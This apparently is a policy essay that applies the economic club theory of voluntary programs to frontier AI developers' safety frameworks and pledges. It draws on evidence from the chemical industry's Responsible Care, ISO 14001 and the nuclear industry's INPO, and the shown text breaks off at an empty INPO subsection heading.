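# Club theory of voluntary programs applied to frontier AI safety commitments

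## How club theory explains voluntary programs

Club theory is the branch of economics that deals with goods a group can share among its members and withhold from everyone else. Since about 2000, political scientists, and later economists, have used it to explain voluntary programs, in which firms accept rules the law does not impose in return for the benefits of membership. Most of their cases come from environmental policy. For example, a paper mill or chemical plant joins a program, promises to pollute less than its regulator would allow, and may then put the program's name on its letterhead. Club theorists ask why a profit-seeking firm would join, and whether it will keep its promise once it can use the name.

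The same puzzle arises with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them have published safety frameworks, which set out which model capabilities would be dangerous and what the developer will do when they appear. They have also promised governments, at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and since, to write and follow such policies, mostly without a law requiring it. Careful testing takes time and money that a rival may decline to spend, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company tested as carefully as it claims, just as a paper mill's customers can't easily tell how much it pollutes the river. However, the theory was developed to explain pollution programs, so it applies to AI only by analogy, and the analogy has weak points, including the very small number of frontier developers.

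### From public goods to club goods

Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if law and technology allow its supplier to keep people out. Private goods, such as sandwiches, are both rival and excludable. Public goods, such as clean air, are neither, so people can enjoy them without contributing, which economists call free-riding. Common-pool resources, such as fish in the open sea, are rival but hard to fence off. Many people can share a club good, such as a toll bridge or golf course, without using it up, but its supplier can exclude outsiders.

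The political scientists Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, trace the theory to James Buchanan's 1965 article "An Economic Theory of Clubs", as is customary. Buchanan's clubs exist to supply their members with a shared good that the members pay for, as golfers' subscriptions pay for the greens. Extra members are welcome at first because they spread the fixed costs, but eventually they crowd the course. A club therefore has to decide together how good a course to build and how many members to admit. Buchanan judged the result by the welfare of the average member and ignored outsiders, as the economists van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010) point out in *Green Clubs*, a working paper of the same title. That omission is harmless for golf but matters a good deal for pollution.

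*The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) treats voluntary environmental programs as clubs in Buchanan's sense, with two changes. First, members contribute mainly by following the club's rules (fitting filters, keeping records, letting an auditor in) and only a little through fees. Second, their contributions produce a public good, cleaner air, which outsiders enjoy for free. In return, members get goodwill from people whose opinion matters to them, such as customers, investors, regulators and neighbours. Goodwill attached to the club's name is a club good because only members may use the name and one member's use of it does not stop another's. The name usually comes as a certificate, according to *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall, Ji and Potoski, 2014). Membership then serves as evidence of good conduct for people who cannot observe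 the conduct themselves.

A firm can clean up on its own and say so, but outsiders have little reason to believe it, because they cannot see inside the plant and the firm can quietly drop its policy the next year. Potoski and Prakash argue that a program's rules are harder to change than one company's policy, and that many firms advertising one name get more recognition for the money than each would get advertising its own. On this view, the underlying problem is missing information. Some firms would behave better if they were rewarded for it, and some customers and regulators would reward them, but the two sides cannot identify each other.

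Judging whether a program works requires separating its effect from what members would have done anyway. A firm may save money by wasting less solvent, whether or not it belongs to a club. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash's 2005 article on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, therefore defines the club's contribution as whatever members do beyond what their private motives alone would have produced. Similarly, an AI developer may test its models for dangerous behaviour because it wants a product that works. If such developers are the ones that join, members will look better than non-members even though the program caused none of the difference, which statisticians call a selection effect.

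### Getting firms to join, and keeping them to the rules

A club that produces a public good has to solve two collective-action problems, situations in which parties acting in their own interest produce a result they would all rather avoid. It must persuade enough firms to take on the costs of membership, and it must stop members from shirking, which means enjoying the benefits of membership without meeting the standard. A firm that benefits from the public good without joining the club is free-riding rather than shirking.

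A firm joins a voluntary program if it expects the benefits to exceed the costs of meeting the membership standard, which is what the firm must do to join and stay in. The benefits might include a higher price for a certified product, leniency from a regulator, or the absence of protests. A stricter standard raises both the benefits and the costs, because it makes the credential more impressive but harder for firms to obtain. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash describe this tension between attracting members and upholding standards as inherent in all clubs. No level of strictness is best for every program, because the public benefit depends on the number of members multiplied by the improvement each one makes. A lax program with a thousand members can therefore produce more public benefit than a strict one with twenty.

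The value of membership also depends on how many firms join. More members make the program's name better known, but this gain eventually runs out, because once every firm has joined, membership no longer helps anyone tell the leaders from the rest. Universal membership is unlikely in an industry with thousands of plants, but every leading AI developer can quickly sign the same pledge, after which signing no longer distinguishes them from one another. The pledge may still protect the industry's shared reputation, which one firm's accident can damage for all. That reputation is not excludable within the industry, so firms that stay outside the program benefit from it too. Some trade associations address this by requiring their members to participate.

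Once a firm has joined, it profits most by keeping the credential and skipping the work the program requires. If enough members do this and it becomes known, the credential loses its value for everybody, including those who did the work. Potoski and Prakash list three remedies: outside audits, public disclosure of information about members, and sanctions on those who fall short. They call these "swords", presumably after Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are but words.

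### Standards and swords

Two sets of rules therefore determine most of what a program can achieve. Potoski and Prakash call them "club standards", which set out what members must do, and "swords", the monitoring and enforcement that hold members to those standards. Standards range from lenient to stringent, and swords from weak to strong. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) uses "weak sword" for a program with slight monitoring and sanctions. Combining the two scales gives four designs. The table shows their consequences, which follow from the incentives already described.

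| | Weak swords | Strong swords |
|---|---|---|
| **Lenient standards** | Joining costs little and there is hardly anything to shirk. Many firms join, few change what they do. | Members do what they promised, which was not much. An informed outsider gives the credential modest weight. |
| **Stringent standards** | Members promise a great deal and can save a great deal by shirking. The credential is impressive until somebody looks behind it. | The credential is worth most and costs most. Few firms join, perhaps mainly those that met the standard already. |

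Potoski and Prakash reserve the word "greenwash" for programs that impose no real obligations but still convey an impression of stewardship, which is the extreme case of lenient standards and weak swords. Green (2015), in *The strength of weakness*, uses the term pseudo-clubs for the even looser groupings found in climate policy. Stringent standards and strong swords are not right for every program, because members ultimately pay for inspections and a design that attracts only the best firms may leave the worst polluters unchanged. Potoski and Prakash maintain that no single design suits every program, since each has to fit its industry and the outsiders whose goodwill it seeks. Still, stringent standards with weak swords seem the most misleading of the four designs, because outsiders who read only the standard will overrate the program, and the standard is usually the part that a sponsor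 (the government, industry body or non-profit that sets the program up) publishes.

### How likely must detection be?

A small sum shows how strong a sword has to be. The numbers are invented for illustration. Keeping the club's rules for a year costs a firm 20, membership is worth 30 to it, and a firm that the club catches shirking loses the 30. A firm that complies ends the year with 30 − 20 = 10. A firm that shirks spends nothing and keeps the 30 unless the club catches it, so if $q$ is the chance of detection, shirking pays $30(1-q)$ on average. Complying is at least as good when

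$$10 \ge 30(1-q), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q \ge \tfrac{20}{30} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

With a detection chance of 0.2, shirking pays 24 and complying pays 10, so a firm that considers only money will shirk. The chance of detection needed to deter shirking is the cost of compliance divided by the value of membership. A sponsor who tightens the standard without making membership more valuable therefore needs to detect shirking more reliably.

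A fine of 70 on top of the lost 30 would lower the required chance of detection to 20/100, so detection at 0.2 would suffice, but a voluntary program cannot easily collect fines because members can resign instead of paying. This is why van 't Veld and Kotchen, citing earlier work by Lenox and Nash, observe that expulsion may be the only penalty available. The most a club can then take from a member is the value of membership, so the threat of expulsion is weak when membership is worth little.

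The two-thirds figure does depend on the firm's looking no further than the current year. It is a special case of a condition in van 't Veld and Kotchen's model, with the future and the club's fees left out. In the full version the club expels a cheat for good, so a firm that shirks puts all its later benefits at risk. Let $\delta$ be the weight that a firm gives to next year's money relative to this year's. With the same 20 and 30, and still no fees, the condition becomes

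$$10 \ge \frac{(1-\delta)(1-q)}{q}\times 20.$$

For a firm that ignores the future ($\delta = 0$), the minimum detection probability is again two thirds. It falls to one half if the firm values next year's money half as much as this year's ($\delta = 0.5$). At $\delta = 0.9$ it is one sixth, so a detection probability of 0.2, which was too low in the one-year case, is now enough to keep the firm compliant. Patient firms need much less monitoring, provided that expulsion is permanent and membership will still be worth having in later years. It is doubtful that a frontier AI developer in a close race meets those conditions. If its managers believe that the next two years will decide who leads the industry, they have reason to give little weight to the long-term value of a good reputation, and the club would need a detection probability closer to two thirds.

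So far the credential has been worth 30 however many members cheat. Suppose instead that outsiders can roughly estimate the share of shirkers, $s$, and discount the credential's value to $30(1-s)$. Suppose also that some managers will never cheat. An honest member now earns $30(1-s) - 20$, which is negative once the share of shirkers passes one third. Honest firms then start to leave. Shirkers stay because they have no compliance costs to recover and still gain from the credential. Their share therefore rises, which lowers the credential's value further and drives out more honest firms.

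The damage begins well before a third of the members shirk. When a fifth shirk, the credential is worth 24, a complying firm gains a net 4, and the required chance of detection in the one-year calculation rises from two thirds to five sixths. Members that were only just willing to comply then stop. A program without checks can also go wrong at the start through adverse selection, because it is most attractive to the firms with the most to hide, which get the same credential as everyone else at no cost.

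### Congestion, free-riding and the choice of sponsor

Van 't Veld and Kotchen turned Potoski and Prakash's verbal argument into a formal model. They mainly wanted to find out whether it matters if a government, an industry association or a campaign group runs the club, a question the earlier literature had hardly addressed.

Their firms are identical, and each sells one unit of a product. Consumers cannot see how cleanly a firm produced it, so without a club nobody can charge extra for clean production and nobody bothers with it. A club sets a standard, checks its members and lends them a label. Buyers pay a premium for labelled goods because they get something out of them personally, such as better health or a warm glow. They pay nothing for the cleaner air, which they would breathe whether they bought the labelled good or not. The club has running costs, which the members share. Cost per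 member falls at first as more firms join and later rises, because a large club is harder to negotiate in and to monitor. (The authors note that buyers' enthusiasm might sag as well, once green products have lost their "eco-snob" appeal.)

The earlier numbers illustrate the two forces in the model, with the standard held fixed. Members receive a premium of 30 and spend 20 on compliance, which leaves 10 before club costs. Suppose the club cost per member is lowest with ten members, at 4, and rises by 0.4 with each further member. If anyone may join, firms will keep joining until there are 25 members, when the club cost reaches 10 and there is nothing left to gain. An open club therefore grows too big because of congestion, since each newcomer considers only its own gain and ignores the extra cost it puts on the others. The public benefit has the opposite effect. Suppose each complying member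 also does some good for people who buy nothing. Neither buyers nor firms take that into account, so on this score the club ends up too small.

| Public benefit per member | Best number of members | Total value at that number | Total value with 10 members | Total value with 25 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 60 | 0 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 122.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 25 | 250 | 160 | 250 |
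| 16 | 32.5 | 422.5 | 220 | 400 |

(The half-members come from treating membership as a continuous quantity, as van 't Veld and Kotchen do.) An industry association wants the highest profit per member, so it would prefer ten members. A campaign group wants as much clean production as possible, so it admits every firm willing to join, which gives 25. A government that cares about total welfare would choose the best number if it could. It would charge an entry fee of 5 if there were no public benefit, and pay each member a subsidy of 3 if the public benefit were 16. But governments often turn to voluntary programs because they lack the political support for taxes and mandates. Such a government also ends up with the open club of 25, because it cannot easily turn away a firm that meets the published standard.

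In the illustration, the industry club does better when the public benefit per member is below 4, and the open club does better above that. At 10 the two distortions cancel and open entry produces the right size; beyond 10 even the open club is too small. Van 't Veld and Kotchen prove results of the same shape with the standard free to vary. They also find that a government that cannot charge or subsidise picks the same standard as the campaign group, because open entry eliminates the private gains and leaves only the public benefit for either of them to maximise. An industry association that caps its membership at ten may be in breach of antitrust law, but if it has to stay open, its members make no profit from the club and have no reason to found one. When the public benefit is small, a government may therefore do best to exempt the industry club from antitrust rules.

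These results assume perfect monitoring. When the club misses some cheats, the outcome depends on whether buyers can see expulsions. If they can't, firms keep joining an open club even after honest membership stops being profitable, because a cheat can still make money there. Buyers can work this out and refuse to pay extra for the label, so an open club fails unless it catches every cheat. A sponsor that can limit membership can succeed with less than perfect monitoring. Van 't Veld and Kotchen conclude that where monitoring is expensive, a government may prefer to hand the program to a campaign group, or to an industry body with an antitrust exemption.

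Public expulsions reverse the advice. An outside firm stays out if its entry would lead members to cheat, because it knows that expulsions would follow, buyers would abandon the label, and it would lose what it spent to join. In the illustration, with patient firms ($\delta = 0.9$), free inspections and one cheat in four detected, members remain honest as long as each nets at least 6 a year. With ten members, each nets exactly 6. An eleventh would reduce that to 5.6, so the club stops growing at ten, the size the industry wanted, without refusing anyone. The paper therefore finds that a government or an industry sponsor may deliberately monitor imperfectly even when perfect monitoring would cost no more. In this case, the government prefers running the club itself to delegating it to campaigners.

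Applying this model to AI takes judgement. It assumes identical firms in perfect competition and a single club, and van 't Veld and Kotchen list rivalry between clubs and differences between firms among its omissions. Crowding is unlikely to be the main worry with so few frontier developers. The public benefit of preventing a serious AI accident is presumably large compared with any premium customers would pay for a safer model. That would put AI near the bottom of the table or below it, where a club designed around its members' profits does worst and there is a case for subsidising membership. The result about expulsions applies best to AI, because it depends on what outsiders can learn and has little to do with pollution. If a club of developers never discloses which members failed its checks, outsiders have reason to trust its name only as far as they believe the checks catch everything.

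### Rival accounts, and the people who are supposed to pay

Some scholars take the more cynical view, known as preemption, that firms found voluntary programs to head off regulation by persuading the public that somebody is already dealing with the problem. Potoski and Prakash grant that this is plausible in a number of cases, including the voluntary climate programs that the George W. Bush administration set up in place of binding rules. But they object that preemption cannot explain why campaign groups unsympathetic to the firms have founded programs in forestry and fishing. They add that a program founded for bad reasons may later become a serious one, and that what matters is whether firms change their behavior. Another difficulty follows from the definitions above. Avoiding regulation benefits the whole industry, including firms that don't join, so it cannot by itself induce any one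 firm to pay for membership. The exception is a firm so large that it would bear the whole cost alone rather than see the regulation pass, and an industry made up of a few very large companies may contain several such firms.

Sociologists offer a more charitable explanation, in which firms in an industry learn from one another what decent conduct is and mostly want to follow it. Potoski and Prakash's example is the United Nations Global Compact, which its founders meant as a forum for spreading good practice. A member that falls short in such a program probably did not know how to comply or lacked the staff. Which explanation is right matters in practice, because training helps firms that do not know how to comply but does not stop firms that have calculated that they benefit from cheating. Potoski and Prakash regard it as an empirical question whether norms are enough to stop shirking, and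 evaluators of environmental programs have found real improvement in some and none in others.

A weakness in club theory itself deserves more attention than either of these rivals. The theory depends on outsiders to reward members, and those outsiders can shirk too. In a 2009 survey that Potoski and Prakash cite, 60% of consumers said they had bought a product specifically for its environmental qualities, yet mass markets for green goods had failed to appear in most categories. A shopper who pays extra for clean production bears the cost alone but shares the cleaner air with everyone, so she has an incentive to let others pay. Programs have done better where the rewarder gets a private benefit. Buyers of appliances with the American government's Energy Star label, for instance, have lower electricity bills. Outsiders may also punish nonmembers without rewarding members. In Potoski and Prakash's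 example, investors might punish a chemical firm for staying out of a program its competitors have joined, but give members nothing extra. Membership then works like a tax on doing business. The threat of punishment can fill a program quickly, but managers have trouble justifying spending whose only benefit is avoiding that punishment.

The sponsor can also act in bad faith. Because reputations change slowly, it can earn one for strict standards and then weaken them while the reputation lasts. Or it can tighten the standards once members have spent too much on compliance to leave. Potoski and Prakash recommend rules governing how a program's rules can be changed. The International Organization for Standardization, which runs ISO 14001, requires approval from two thirds of the members who took part in developing a standard and three quarters of all voting members. An AI company that writes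 its own safety framework and can revise it at will has no such restraint unless a wider program imposes one.

### Four questions to ask of a program

The answers to four questions are mostly enough to judge whether a program is likely to change its members' behavior.

1. Who may join, and what must they do? The answer should include who can alter the requirements later, and whether members had met them before they joined.
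2. Who checks? An auditor whom the member chooses and pays is a different thing from an inspector who answers to the other members or to the public.
3. What happens to a member that shirks? Expulsion counts for little if membership was worth little, or if nobody outside hears of it.
4. Who rewards membership, and what do they get out of doing so?

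## Responsible Care and ISO 14001 in the chemical and manufacturing industries

These questions are easier to answer for older programs than for AI pledges, because researchers can compare members' promises with years of pollution records. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's program, and ISO 14001, a management standard, both set out how firms should organise their environmental work but leave the amount of pollution to the firms and their regulators. Through the 1990s, chemical companies assessed their own compliance with Responsible Care, whereas a plant that wants an ISO 14001 certificate needs an outside audit.

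### Bhopal and the industry's shared reputation

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, quote managers at other companies who expected to suffer for it too. Insurance underwriters grew wary of anything to do with chemicals, including operations that posed no hazard to the public. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to polls that King and Lenox (2000) cite in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. People did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

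The companies shared a reputation, and Barnett and King explain why one firm's accident can damage it for the rest. Outsiders can't see which plants are careful, so they judge all of them by news about one. Governments and campaigners may also find it simpler to punish a whole industry. When the US government could not establish which firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged every chemical producer a fee towards the clean-up. Barnett and King also cite earlier research showing the same problem in other industries. A drug recall took about 1% off the share prices of rival drug makers, and when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

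An industry's reputation is a shared resource, like a fishery. A firm that skimps on safety keeps the savings, but the damage to the reputation hurts every firm, so firms have a reason to bind one another with common rules. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that associations imposed them only in industries that the public thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

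### How the early program worked

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, since renamed the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members, which accounted for most of the industry's output, had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but did not specify results. The pollution code, for example, required companies to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could therefore comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

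Responsible Care had very weak swords, in the terms of the previous section. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Members could "move at the pace that's right for them", in the association's words, as long as they reported some progress. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote, though it had begun to offer slow members help. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The board consisted of executives from the member companies, and antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish each other.

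Some scholars thought that peer pressure would make up for this. Chief executives dislike being embarrassed in front of their peers, and the association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year where laggards could feel that embarrassment and also learn from better companies. Managers might even come to want what the codes required. King and Lenox warned that membership might instead act as a smoke screen. After an accident, a member could point to the codes and claim that it had followed accepted practice, which would protect it from some of the blame and so weaken its reasons for taking care. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) draws on his studies with King and with Nash and treats adverse selection as a separate danger from shirking.

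### Who joined, and whether they cleaned up

King and Lenox tested these views with the Toxics Release Inventory, a US government register to which plants above a certain size must report their emissions. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of these firms were members of the program, and by 1996, 160 were. Members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

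King and Lenox adjusted emissions for the toxicity of the chemicals and the size of the plant, because total pounds alone would have been misleading. They weighted 246 chemicals using the size of the accidental spill that requires an emergency response. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

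Members were larger than non-members, more concentrated in chemicals, and better known to a panel of business students. They also operated in dirtier branches of the industry and polluted more than other firms in the same branch. This looks like adverse selection, but the 1990 figures are poor evidence for it because most of those firms presumably belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, so the program can't have attracted them. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide a better test. They too polluted more than their peers, but the difference was smaller and barely statistically significant. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have only looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more scrupulously.

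They found no sign of the unravelling described in the previous section, in which clean firms leave to protect their reputations. A firm that left Responsible Care also had to leave the trade association and lose its lobbying and contacts. This may have kept honest members in a program whose credential was worth little to them.

King and Lenox found that the scores of Responsible Care members improved slightly more slowly than those of non-members. The gap was 0.045 a year, on a scale on which firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, to remove permanent differences between firms that were not captured in their data, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This test is weak because only firms that joined or left during the period provide evidence about the effect of membership. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to claim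 that the program slowed its members' improvement, and are more confident that it did not speed it up relative to other firms.

Their before-and-after comparison is less favorable to the program. After allowing for differences between firms, the annual rate of emissions reduction increased by about 11 percentage points among non-members once the program began, but by only about 2 among members. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the period, so an association that published only that total could have reported an impressive success. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's long-run progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

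King and Lenox suggest that the program may still have helped indirectly by drawing outsiders' attention to the firms that stayed out, which then improved under pressure. That benefit would make the program look less effective in a comparison of members with non-members. But it doesn't explain why the members' own improvement hardly accelerated.

The evidence concerns an early version of Responsible Care. In the same Duke Chronicle report, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security program that included third-party verification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that changes to the program seemed to have helped, and that participants had become more likely to have management systems that were reducing their toxic waste. His revised view deserves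 some weight because he had co-written the most damaging study.

### Share prices after other firms' accidents

The best evidence in favour of the early program comes from Barnett and King, who studied its effect on the industry's reputation. They searched newspapers and wire services for accidents at American chemical plants between 1980 and 2000 and kept 92 in which someone was injured or killed. They excluded Bhopal as too extreme, along with accidents that coincided with other important news about the company. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of other firms with chemical operations, from a sample of 735, departed from their expected values over the next five days.

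Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the drop was about 1.1%. Investors were by then marking down these other firms about as much as the firms that had the accidents, which lost 1.0% on average over the whole period. After the program began, the other firms' losses were negligible.

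Barnett and King tested whether memories of Bhopal had simply faded by adding the time since the disaster to their model, and it explained nothing further. They also compared accidents at member firms with accidents elsewhere. Their estimates imply that, before the program, an accident at an association member cost other chemical firms about 0.8 of a percentage point more than an accident at a non-member. Afterwards, it cost them about 0.3 of a point less than an accident at a non-member. Investors becoming calmer in general would not by itself produce that reversal. Barnett and King think greater openness caused it. Members gave thousands of plant tours and talked to local officials about risks and emergency plans, so the public learned less from an accident that it didn't already know.

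The shares of firms that had stayed out of the program recovered just as well as those of members. Barnett and King looked for extra protection for members and found none, whether the accident was at a member or a non-member. The program's main measurable benefit was therefore not a club good, because firms that contributed nothing could not be excluded from it. On a strict reading of club theory, few firms should have joined. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* reports evidence from a ten-year study of the industry that firms took part to sustain a generally useful institution rather than to gain a reward reserved for members. This fits King and Lenox's finding that members were large, well known and heavily invested in chemicals. A company like Du Pont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it gains from protecting it even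 if a thousand smaller firms contribute nothing.

Such a company has a good reason to found a program and pay for its publicity, but whether it also has a reason to do the work the program requires depends on what outsiders can see. King and Lenox observe that a fishermen's union can protect its members only by preserving the fish, whereas a chemical trade association can protect its members by improving perceptions without reducing pollution. Together, the two studies suggest that something like this happened, since the industry's reputation recovered while members' emissions fell no faster than nonmembers'. Members may still have become safer, however. King and Lenox measured routine emissions, and Barnett and King measured investors' reactions to accidents, but neither study tried to measure whether accidents had become rarer.

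### ISO 14001

The International Organization for Standardization launched ISO 14001 in October 1996. By 2010 about 250,000 facilities in 155 countries had joined. A facility must first review its environmental practices, then carry out a plan for managing them, decide who is responsible for what, and have a procedure for correcting problems. The standard sets no limit on emissions. A company may declare that it complies, but the organization strongly encourages outside audits, and certified facilities undergo one every year.

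Setting up an ISO 14001 system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility, according to figures in Potoski and Prakash's 2005 study, and a US environmental official told them that large facilities spent about $1 million. An audit may also uncover violations that a regulator can then punish. In return, facilities get a certification that regulators and industrial customers recognise. One state official called it a "gold standard" among such programs, but said few regulators would exempt a certified plant from inspection altogether. Ford required its suppliers to obtain certification. Ordinary consumers seem to matter much less. Of three plant managers whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed, only one described certification as a signal to consumers.

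| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | ISO 14001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join, and what must they do? | Trade association members, who must adopt six codes and set their own targets | Any facility, whatever its record, that sets up a management system |
| Who checks? | The company itself, once a year | An outside auditor, once a year |
| What happens to a member that shirks? | The association offers help; it had expelled nobody | No clear penalty |
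| Who rewards membership? | Investors and neighbours, who reward the whole industry | Regulators and industrial customers |

Potoski and Prakash asked whether ISO 14001 certification made facilities comply with the law more often. They studied 3,709 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. For each, they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as out of compliance. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year.

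That raw comparison could reflect a selection effect, so Potoski and Prakash used a two-stage model. The first stage predicted each facility's chance of certifying, largely from 1995 and 1996 data such as its size, emissions, inspections and compliance record. Facilities with patchy compliance records were about twice as likely to join as those that had always complied or never had. The second stage estimated the effect of certification on later compliance while holding most of these factors constant. It also allowed for unmeasured traits. For example, if facilities that certified despite a low predicted chance of doing so also had unexpectedly bad compliance records, the model would attribute part of those records to the unmeasured traits that had led them to certify.

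The two are easier to separate with a variable that affects a facility's compliance only by influencing whether it certifies. Potoski and Prakash chose emissions, reasoning that clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and paperwork rather than quantities. But heavy polluters may attract closer scrutiny that a count of past inspections doesn't capture. The results hold without assuming that emissions affect compliance only through certification, but the model then relies on a technical assumption about how the unmeasured traits are distributed.

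On this method, certification reduced the time that a facility spent out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, which Potoski and Prakash translate into 25 days a year. The reported standard error is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 4 to about 50 days. Most of the estimated effect depends on the model's adjustments, since the raw difference was only four days. The adjustments may well be right. They imply that the facilities that certified would otherwise have done worse than average, which is plausible for plants with patchy records.

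The estimated effect was slightly smaller in a sample restricted to facilities with perfect records, but the difference is well within the margin of error. If it is real, a club that admits only the best firms may leave out those with the most room to improve.

Potoski and Prakash nevertheless class ISO 14001 as a program with a weak sword. Members must show that they have a working management system, but not that their compliance has improved, and the program seems to have no way of punishing those that fall short. Potoski and Prakash admit that they have no direct evidence of why the program would work, but they suggest two possible reasons. A management system may help plants that break the law because nobody there knows what it requires. The external audit may guard against deliberate violations, as the regulators and managers they interviewed repeatedly mentioned. Other researchers are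 less convinced that such systems reduce pollution. Darnall and Kim (2012), in *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements*, place Potoski and Prakash among the optimists and King and Lenox among the doubters.

### What audits, disclosure and expulsion add

ISO 14001 had outside audits and a measurable benefit, while early Responsible Care had neither. Potoski and Prakash draw attention to this contrast, but the programs also differed in other ways, such as ISO 14001 firms having customers who could insist on a certificate. The studies also covered different years, and one measured emissions while the other measured legal compliance. King's later, more favourable view of Responsible Care concerns a period when the industry was adding third-party verification, which is consistent with audits having helped. But the industry was also replacing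 its codes with a management system, which could explain the change instead. This evidence makes a reasonable case for audits, though nobody has isolated their effect.

Plant tours reassured neighbours and seem to have protected the chemical industry's reputation, but they did not let anyone rank one company against another. The government's emissions register made that comparison possible. King and Lenox used it to find that Responsible Care members were not improving faster than non-members, and they remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. A program that discloses only reassuring information may relieve the pressure on its members before they have improved.

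These cases provide very little evidence about expulsion, because neither program used it. If the estimate for ISO 14001 is right, audits can do some good without a serious threat of punishment. King and Lenox suspect that sanctions would have helped Responsible Care if "informed outsiders" had administered them. They reason that competitors might use penalties against each other, and that an outsider who can't investigate will punish the wrong firms. They give the example of film ratings, which the American studios' trade association leaves to an independent board.

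Darnall and colleagues compared the design rules of more than 400 voluntary environmental programs worldwide, sponsored by governments, industry and non-profits, and found considerable variation. In some programs, weak monitoring allows firms to shirk even where the standards are strong, and customers have trouble telling these programs from better ones. These conclusions concern the programs' written rules, not how members later behaved. In a later study of 189 prominent ecolabels, Darnall and colleagues examined whether shoppers could use a sponsor's identity as a clue to the strength of a label's rules. They concluded that sponsorship does signal rule strength (*The institutional design of ecolabels: Sponsorship signals rule strength*, 2017).

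### From yearly pollution to rare disasters

All these results depend on outcomes that recur. Plants emit something every year, so King and Lenox had more than 22,000 yearly observations of plants, but they could still explain only a small part of the variation. They studied emissions partly because accidents are too rare to show much about a firm's performance.

Suppose that each of 160 members has a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster in any year, and that a program halves it. (The numbers are invented.) The chance of a decade without any disaster is about 45% with the program and 20% without it, so a clean decade would be only mild evidence that the program worked. With five members, which is closer to the number of frontier AI developers, the figures are about 97.5% and 95%, so a clean decade would be almost no evidence of whether the members were keeping their promises.

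An evaluator of an AI program would therefore have to look at earlier steps, such as whether developers ran the tests they had promised and how they responded to the results. The ISO 14001 study took this approach by measuring whether plants obeyed rules about equipment and procedures, but it did not establish how much obeying those rules reduces harm. The plants were also subject to binding law enforced by government inspectors, and Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would still be effective if that law were weaker. AI developers face far less law of this kind, so the finding is weaker support for AI pledges than it first appears.

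## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely than chemical manufacturing does. At most a few dozen companies run all the plants, serious accidents are rare, and one accident can turn the public against the whole industry. Since 1979 these companies have belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body through which their engineers inspect one another's plants. INPO sends in outside inspectors, which early Responsible Care did not, and it can threaten a member with consequences worse than embarrassment. However, it has always worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to shut down, so it is hard to tell how well such a club would work without a regulator.

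### Why every operator joined

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The accident exposed a shortage of people competent to run nuclear plants, and the utilities founded INPO soon afterwards. According to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026), they did so without federal direction, though the Kemeny Commission, the government's inquiry into the accident, then endorsed INPO as a suitable body to set standards and evaluate plants. But INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says the commission helped influence the founding. If that is right, the utilities may have been acting partly to keep ahead of the government.

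Every company with legal authority to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member ever since. There were 27 in 2007. INPO attributes this to the operators recognising that they share a reputation, but an operator outside INPO would benefit from that reputation too. Members also get benefits that INPO can withhold. They exchange reports of equipment failures and operating mistakes through a secure website, and a suspended member would have trouble insuring its plants.

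### Inspections, grades and insurance

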